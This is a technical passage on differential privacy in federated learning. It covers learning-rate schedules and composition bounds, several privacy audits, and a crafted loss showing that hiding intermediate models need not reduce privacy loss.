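Sun and colleagues tested much weaker pulls. After 600 rounds, two Noisy-FedAvg runs on neighbouring data were 31.33 apart. With κ = 0.1, the distance was 18.52 and accuracy rose slightly, from 60.67% to 60.94%. With κ = 1, the distance fell to 6.34 and accuracy to 56.33%. A moderate pull therefore looks useful for limiting a client's influence, but these values of κ are probably too small to satisfy the theorem's condition that κ exceed M.

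### Steps that shrink while the noise stays fixed

In their main experiments, Sun and colleagues divide the learning rate by the round number, but the clients add the same noise σ to their models in every round. Alice's greatest possible influence therefore shrinks as 1/t while the noise that hides it stays the same, so the privacy loss from round t is only mu_1/t.

Composition then gives

mu = mu_1 × √(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²)

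The sum never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.645), so mu never exceeds 1.28 × mu_1. This holds for any loss, smooth or not, even against an observer who sees the model after every round. The paper's bound is mu_1 × √(2 − 1/T), which approaches 1.41 × mu_1 as T grows, and it covers only the final model. The term 2 − 1/T is the standard simple upper bound on the same sum of squares.

| Rounds T | Composition, every round visible | Sun and colleagues' bound, final model only |
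|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.12 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 1.28 | 1.41 |
| 600 | 1.28 | 1.41 |

The two schedules that reduce the learning rate within a round lead to different privacy costs. If the rate restarts at η in every round, each round can move the model as far as the last one did, and linear losses again give a cost that grows with √T. If the rate keeps falling with every local step across rounds, composition gives a constant bound, as it does for the rate η/t.

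For this last schedule, Sun and colleagues also claim that the privacy cost doesn't depend on K. The first round contradicts this, because its step sizes add up to η × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K), which is 2.28η for K = 5 and 5.88η for K = 200. The proof bounds this sum using a factor described as a constant, but that factor has to grow with the logarithm of K.

Shrinking the steps makes the privacy cost constant because the clients contribute less and less. With the rate η/t, the total distance the clients' updates can move the model grows only like 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T. This total is 5.19 times the first round's distance after 100 rounds and 6.97 times after 600. Between those rounds, the standard deviation of the accumulated noise grows from 10s to 24.5s.

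Suppose all clients have linear losses and agree on the direction. The ratio of their shared progress to the noise peaks after two rounds, at 1.06 times its first-round value. It falls to 0.52 times the first-round value after 100 rounds and 0.28 times after 600. Alice's influence on the final model, relative to the noise, falls at the same rate because her updates shrink along with everyone else's. On an ordinary loss, later updates can also correct earlier noise, but they too shrink as 1/t, while each round adds the same amount of noise.

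With a constant learning rate, the ratio and the privacy cost both grow with √T. An operator who lowers the learning rate to improve accuracy would normally want to lower the noise too. The algorithm of Noble and colleagues does this automatically, because it adds noise to the gradients and then multiplies both by the learning rate. Each round then has the same privacy cost as before, and the total again grows with √T.

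Sun and colleagues compare their factor of √(2 − 1/T) with results such as Noble and colleagues' √(T × K) law, and conclude that their analysis removes the growth. But most of the difference comes from the schedule. Their factor applies when the updates shrink and the noise stays fixed, while Noble and colleagues' noise shrinks along with the updates.

### What the experiments measured

Sun and colleagues trained image classifiers and tracked sensitivity, their term for the distance between two runs after local training on neighbouring datasets. They compared all four schedules on LeNet, a small network.

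| Learning rate | After 100 rounds | 200 | 400 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 19.77 | 29.24 | 36.37 | 37.98 |
| Restarting each round | 15.36 | 28.44 | 36.24 | 38.15 |
| Falling each round | 15.24 | 24.33 | 27.77 | 29.03 |
| Falling each step | 14.33 | 22.14 | 24.11 | 24.68 |

All four curves flatten. Sun and colleagues take this as support for their theorems, but the distance would also flatten because ordinary training slows as the model fits its data. In the linear example, training never slows this way. Measurements on one ordinary pair of datasets also can't show that no worse pair exists.

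Privacy also depends on how large the distance is relative to the noise, so a stable distance can still mean weak privacy. With 20 clients and σ = 0.1, the noise from 600 rounds adds up to a standard deviation of about 0.55 in any one direction, and a distance of 29 is more than 50 times that.

Some of the results fit the theory poorly. Sun and colleagues report that larger values of K raise the distance at first but don't change where it ends up. They call this consistent with their analysis, but their bound for a learning rate that falls each round is proportional to K. They also write that ViT-Small, a larger network, ends up no more sensitive than ResNet-18, although their figures after 1,000 rounds are 36.58 for ViT-Small and 24.17 for ResNet-18. In another test with 20 clients, the distance stayed close to 30 whether each client had 100 or 500 samples. Replacing one sample in 500 should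 matter less than replacing one in 100, so much of the measured distance probably comes from something other than that sample's direct influence.

The most direct evidence comes from a membership attack on 100 clients. The attacker intercepts uploaded models without knowing who sent them and tries to identify ten target clients by inferring the data from the parameters.

| Noise σ | Targets identified after 200 rounds | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
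|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The noise clearly makes this attack harder. With only ten targets, however, a single client changes the success rate by 10 percentage points, and at σ = 0.01 the rate was still rising at the end. This attacker also sees individual uploads during training, which is more information than the theorems allow for. An attack that levels off under those conditions can't confirm a bound on the final model.

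The table shows how much strong noise reduces test accuracy on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 100 clients and K = 50 over 600 rounds. The second column is an illustration that uses composition for a learning rate that falls each round. It assumes a starting rate of 0.01 and C = 10, the clipping threshold from the sensitivity tests.

| Noise σ | mu by composition | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
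|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.3 | training diverged | training diverged |
| 0.1 | 13 | 97.32% | 62.02% |
| 0.01 | 128 | 98.71% | 74.34% |
| 0.001 | 1,280 | 98.94% | 75.38% |

Under these assumptions, the only noise level with a guarantee near the borderline is the one at which the model didn't train. A smaller learning rate or clipping threshold would lower mu in proportion. More clients also help. With 500 clients and σ = 0.1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 68.42%, but the same calculation gives a mu of about 5.7, which is almost no protection.

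The appendix covers four more attacks, which try to recover labels, images, hidden attributes or a copy of the model. Noise weakened all of them. The attacks on labels and images mostly improved more slowly towards the end of training, though with σ = 0.01 label recovery on CIFAR-10 still rose from 32.5% after 100 rounds to 48.2% after 500.

Two of these tests are hard to interpret. The label attack used images from the test set, which the model never trained on, so a high score may simply reflect an accurate classifier. The attribute attack guessed whether a picture showed an animal, and at σ = 0.1 it scored 20.4% after 100 rounds. If that figure is ordinary accuracy on a yes-or-no question, reversing every answer would have given an accuracy of almost 80%.

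## Attacks that test whether hiding intermediate models helps

In the membership attacks on Noisy-FedAvg, the attacker could intercept uploads during training, so those attacks couldn't test a bound that covers only the final model. A privacy audit can test such a bound by training many times with and without one person's data and giving an attacker only the models that a real observer would see. The attacker's success rate then gives a lower bound on epsilon.

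### How an attack gives a lower bound on epsilon

Rearranging the limit that differential privacy sets on an attacker's detection rate gives

epsilon ≥ log((detection rate − delta) / false-alarm rate)

If an attacker detects Alice in 26% of the runs that used her data and in 5% of the runs that didn't, epsilon is at least log(0.26/0.05) = 1.65. Auditors estimate both rates from a limited number of runs, so a careful audit uses the end of the confidence interval that gives the smaller epsilon.

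The estimate is larger if we assume that the attacker's scores with and without Alice follow Gaussians of equal variance. The same two rates then imply mu = Φ⁻¹(0.26) − Φ⁻¹(0.05) = 1.0, which is an epsilon of about 4.4 at delta = 0.00001. This estimate could be wrong if the scores don't follow those distributions.

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, distinguish the true epsilon from the proved upper bound and the audited lower bound. If the two bounds meet, the upper bound can't be lowered, but a gap between them means that either the attack is weak or the proof is loose, and the audit alone can't show which.

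Audits of final models usually found an epsilon well below the one that composition gives. Some researchers therefore conjectured that hiding the intermediate models improves privacy for every loss function. Annamalai (2024) disproved this in *It's Our Loss* by constructing a loss function for which hiding them doesn't improve privacy.

### A loss that stores what every round revealed

The construction uses ordinary noisy gradient descent on a model with a single parameter. One dataset holds ten billion records, all equal to 0. The neighbouring dataset also contains Alice's record, which equals 1. An attacker who sees every round gets one noisy number per round, which is higher by 1 on average if the round used Alice's record. The best test adds up the privacy loss of each number, so the attacker needs only the running total. The loss function is designed to keep this total in the model.

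After the first round, each step works as follows:

1. The loss function rounds the model to the nearest multiple of 10. The rounded part is the stored total, and the remainder is the noisy number from the last round.
2. It calculates the privacy loss of that remainder.
3. It sets the gradient so that the step removes the remainder and adds the new privacy loss, multiplied by 1,000, to the stored total.

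Training then adds fresh noise, plus 1 if the round uses Alice's record. Suppose every record takes part, the noise has standard deviation 1 and the model is at 371.4. The 370 represents a total privacy loss of 0.37, and the remaining 1.4 is the latest noisy number. The privacy loss from that number is 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, so the step removes 1.4 and adds 900. The model moves to 1,270 plus the new noisy number. Noise of this size almost never reaches 5, the level at which it could corrupt the stored total. For larger noise, the total is stored in the hundreds or thousands instead.

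Clipping doesn't prevent this, because the change is spread across the records and each contributes only a tiny gradient. The number of records also has to be huge because random batches vary in size, and a batch that is 1% too large would add 909 instead of 900. With about a billion records per batch, the typical error is only 0.003%.

The attacker decodes the final model once more and gets almost exactly the total that an observer of every round would have calculated. Annamalai ran the training 10,000 times, half of them with the extra record. The audited epsilon matched the proved values of 1, 2, 4 and 10 in runs of both 100 and 1,024 steps. Some estimates were slightly above the proved value because they didn't include confidence intervals.

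With secret sampling at a rate of 1%, 1,024 steps and z = 0.5, Alice's record enters about ten steps. On a linear loss, the final model contains those ten updates under noise of standard deviation 16, so mu is roughly 0.6. For an attacker who sees every step, the approximate sampling formula gives a mu of about 2.3. Hiding the intermediate models therefore helps a great deal on a linear loss, but with the designed loss the attacker did about as well from the final model as from all the steps.

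The result carries over to user-level privacy. If every phone holds one record and takes one local step, DP-FedAvg makes the same calculation.

### Why a bounded domain still gives a cap

Annamalai's training has no projection step, and storing the total requires a wide domain. With z = 10 and 400 rounds, composition gives mu = 2, and the total almost always lies between −8 and 8. The noise has standard deviation 10, so the stored values have to be about 100 apart. If each step of 100 represents a change of 0.01 in the total, the model needs a domain about 160,000 wide.

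The last round's noise caps the privacy loss at roughly the domain diameter divided by the noise, or mu = 16,000 here. Composition reaches that level after about 26 billion rounds. At 400 rounds the burn-in has hardly begun, so the cap doesn't lower the composition value of mu = 2, which the counterexample also gives.

To lower the cap to 2, the server would have to project the model onto a domain only 20 wide. Values 100 apart don't fit in that domain, and the noise would scramble values placed closer together, so a tight cap rules out a full record of training.

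The loss also violates the smoothness condition that most non-convex bounds need. Two models that differ by 0.1 before a step can be about 100 apart after it, and at some points the gradient jumps. Annamalai left open whether the losses people use in practice, such as those of standard neural networks, can also carry this much information into the final model.

### Crafted updates in ordinary neural networks

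*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) audits standard networks with an attacker who chooses a gradient directly, before training starts and without seeing any intermediate model. The gradient has length C, the clipping threshold, and lies entirely in one parameter. After training, the attacker measures how far that parameter has moved. Earlier audits usually planted a mislabelled image and checked whether the final model fitted it. That attack is weaker, partly because the image's gradient doesn't always reach the clipping threshold.

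In a large network, this attack works with a parameter picked at random, because the other records barely move any single parameter. With 128 images per batch and a million parameters, their gradients average at most about 0.0001C per parameter. In a network with 68 parameters and batches of 400, the other records can move each parameter by several times C, so the attacker had to simulate the training first and pick the parameter that moved least.

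In every test the crafted gradient entered training 250 times, but the steps between insertions varied.

| Steps in total | Crafted gradient enters | mu by composition | mu from the final position of the chosen parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | every step | 1 | 1 |
| 1,250 | every 5th step | 1 | 0.45 |
| 6,250 | every 25th step | 1 | 0.20 |

The values of mu are an illustration with z = 15.8. They assume that the rest of training only adds noise to the chosen parameter. If Alice sends the same update in only k of the T rounds, the earlier calculation for identical updates gives

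mu from the final model = k / (z × √T)

Composition gives √k/z, so hiding the intermediate models reduces mu by a factor of √(T/k), which is 1, meaning no reduction, for someone who joins every round. The audits followed this pattern. When the attack inserted its gradient at every step, the audited epsilon matched the proved one on image classifiers and came close to it on the small network. With 5 or 25 steps between insertions, the audited epsilon was still much higher than with the mislabelled image but below the proved epsilon, and the gap was larger at 25 steps.

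For the every-step case, this experiment settles a worst-case question about real networks, since no proof can guarantee that hiding intermediate models helps a user whose update always reaches the threshold in one direction. A typical user's updates vary in size and direction, and the experiment doesn't measure how much they reveal. The attacker also knew the starting model and the composition of every batch, so secret sampling gave no protection.

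The gap at 5 and 25 steps may exist because the noise of the steps in between protects the record, or because a better attacker could make those steps reinforce the record's influence. To test this, Cebere and colleagues let the attacker design the loss as well. In a one-parameter model, the crafted gradient enters only the first step and shifts the model by C. In every later step, the gradients of all the other records are as large as clipping allows, and their direction depends on whether the model is above or below C/2.

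The experiments ran for up to 25 steps, with batches of 1 to 16 records and noise multipliers including 1 and 8. When the batch was large relative to the noise, the final model revealed as much as the model after the first step. When the batch was small relative to the noise, the audited epsilon fell but levelled off above zero. On a convex loss, the influence of a single early step keeps shrinking as 1/√T.

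Cebere and colleagues point out that Annamalai's construction implicitly assumes a large batch, so it overlooks the protection that small batches may give. But large systems use large batches. Google's keyboard training used 6,500 phones per round with z = 7, so the phones' combined updates could move the model much further than independent noise of that size would. For such a system, a proof that later rounds hide an early participation would need conditions on the loss or the domain.

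### Random test users in federated training

Most phones join only a few rounds and train on an ordinary loss. *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much the final model reveals about such a user. The method needs only one training run, which is useful because federated training can take weeks.

One study trained a next-word predictor with 4.1 million parameters on Stack Overflow posts, adding 1,000 simulated test users to 341,000 real ones. Each test user drew one random direction and uploaded an update of length C in that direction whenever it took part. With so many parameters, random directions are almost perpendicular to one another and to the real updates, so each test user works as a separate experiment. Adding the test users lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

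After training, the auditor measures the cosine of the angle between each test user's direction and the final model. For a direction that never entered training, this cosine is close to Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation about 0.0005. The auditor fits another Gaussian to the 1,000 measured cosines and calculates epsilon from how distinguishable the two Gaussians are.

For an attacker who sees every round, the auditor computes the cosine between each direction and the model's change in each round, then keeps the largest value for each direction. A second group of 1,000 test users, who never upload anything, shows how large that maximum gets by chance.

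Training took 2,048 rounds with 167 users each, and every user joined exactly once. The last column gives illustrative values from the formula for k = 1, which assumes that the other rounds only add noise.

| Noise multiplier z | Proved epsilon | Estimate from all rounds | Estimate from the final model | Epsilon if other rounds only add noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 45,800 | 4.60 | – |
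| 0.0496 | 300 | 382 | 1.97 | 2.0 |
| 0.0986 | 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 2.69 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

At z = 0.2317, the epsilon estimated from the final model is about a fiftieth of the proved epsilon. The estimates are close to the values in the last column, so the gap is about what one would expect if 2,048 rounds of noise hid a single update. Stack Overflow training showed no sign of carrying the update forward the way Annamalai's loss does. But the attack measures only along the test user's direction, so it would miss information that training had moved into other directions.

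The estimate from all rounds drops sharply at the highest noise level because the attacker doesn't know which round the test user joined. In that round the signal is 1/z = 4.3 standard deviations of the noise, but the largest of 2,048 pure noise values is typically about 3.4 standard deviations. The proof of epsilon = 30 assumes the attacker knows the round.

With no noise (z = 0), Andrew and colleagues estimate an epsilon of 4.60 from the final model. The true epsilon is infinite, because an attacker who knew everyone else's data and the training schedule could repeat the training without Alice and see that the result differs. The estimate is for a weaker attacker, who knows the test user's update and the final model but not the other users' data.

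Andrew and colleagues stress that their estimate is not a formal bound on the worst case. It relies on three main assumptions:

- The attack is close to the best possible one.
- Test users join training in the same pattern as real users.
- The cosines are close to Gaussian. Statistical tests didn't contradict this, but the paper proves that the method gives the right answer only for a single noisy sum.

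The method can overestimate, as it did when it gave 382 against a proved 300. The more cautious 95% lower bounds for the final model are 1.11, 0.69 and 0.31 in the three noisy runs. With 1,000 test users, such bounds can't demonstrate an epsilon above 6.24, even if detection is perfect. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) also fits a Gaussian model to the scores in a single run, instead of reducing each score to a yes-or-no guess.

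On a small image classifier with a proved upper bound on epsilon of 34.5, the earlier federated audit CANIFE gave an average estimate of 0.88, while the method of Andrew and colleagues gave 6.8. A strong attack demonstrated an epsilon of at least 1.82, so CANIFE's estimate was too low. The true value could be anywhere between 1.82 and 34.5.

When test users joined 2, 4 or 8 times instead of once, the estimates rose steeply. This matches the formula, in which mu from the final model is proportional to k. On handwritten characters, where each of 3,383 users joined five times, the estimate at z = 0.16 was 17.9 using all rounds and 1.20 using only the final model. These experiments varied how often users joined but didn't vary the number of rounds separately, so they don't directly test whether the privacy cost levels off.

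### What natural data reveal when every release is visible

An audit's estimate can fall below the proved epsilon because models are hidden, or because real data is less revealing than the worst case. *Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) tested the second possibility at the user level for Private Evolution, a method that generates synthetic text without training a model on private data. In each round, the server sends everyone the same bank of candidate texts. Each participating user votes for the candidates closest to their own records, and the server adds noise to the clipped vote totals. It then uses the noisy totals to choose and generate the next bank.

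The attacker is the server, which follows the rules but tries to find out whether a particular user is participating. It replaces 64 of the 8,192 candidates with texts that should attract that user's votes. The audit used a 10% chance of participation, z = 1, and a million trials each with and without the user. The proved epsilon for one round of voting is 1.695.

| Attack | Audited epsilon, Yelp reviews | Audited epsilon, tweets |
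|---|---|---|
| Real user, unchanged bank | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Real user, exact copies of their texts in the bank | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Real user, the most effective paraphrases | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Artificial user whose records are random strings | 1.11 | 1.09 |

The best attack on real users reached at most about 40% of the proved epsilon. With artificial users, who vote for random strings, it reached about two thirds, because almost nobody else votes for those strings. The gap for real users arises because their votes overlap with other people's. Hidden models don't explain it, since the server sees the noisy totals in this test.

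Aketi and colleagues also repeated the audit on Yelp data as the bank evolved over several rounds. This audit does not involve hiding either, because the server sees the totals in every round and the accounting adds privacy loss for each round's totals.

A low audited epsilon can't replace the proved one. Modi and colleagues built a filter that removes outlying records during ordinary noisy training. It keeps the same proved epsilon and loses almost no accuracy, yet a broad set of standard audits gave an epsilon near zero. These audits plant unusual records, which the filter removes. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that the true epsilon may be smaller than the proofs show, or the audits may miss some of the privacy loss.

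### What hiding the models gains in accuracy

A proof that takes hidden models into account lets the operator add less noise for the same guarantee, which should make the model more accurate. Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, worked out when this happens for sample-level training on strongly convex, smooth losses. Their bound for the final model levels off, and it is smaller than the composition bound after at most

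1/(h × η) + n/b passes

where h is the strong-convexity constant, η the step size, n the number of records and b the batch size.

In their illustration, h = 1, η = 0.02, n = 50 and b = 2, which gives 75 passes. After 300 passes, the final-model bound is at most about a quarter of the composition bound. Rényi cost is inversely proportional to the noise variance, so the operator could halve the noise's standard deviation and keep the guarantee that composition gives. If training needs only 20 passes, composition may already give the smaller bound, and then hiding the models gains nothing. This explains the paper's title, which states that private training needs either hidden models or fast convergence.

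Ye and Shokri also show how logistic regression can meet the conditions. The operator limits the length of each record's feature vector, which bounds how fast the gradient can change. The operator also clips each record's gradient before adding the penalty on the size of the weights, so that clipping does not conflict with strong convexity.

Neural networks don't meet these conditions. The Stack Overflow model trained with z = 0.234 predicted 20.6% of next words correctly, compared with 25.3% without noise, and its proved epsilon was still 28.9. The low estimates from the final model suggest that most users had far better protection than that, but without a proof the operator can't promise them that protection or use the estimates to justify adding less noise.
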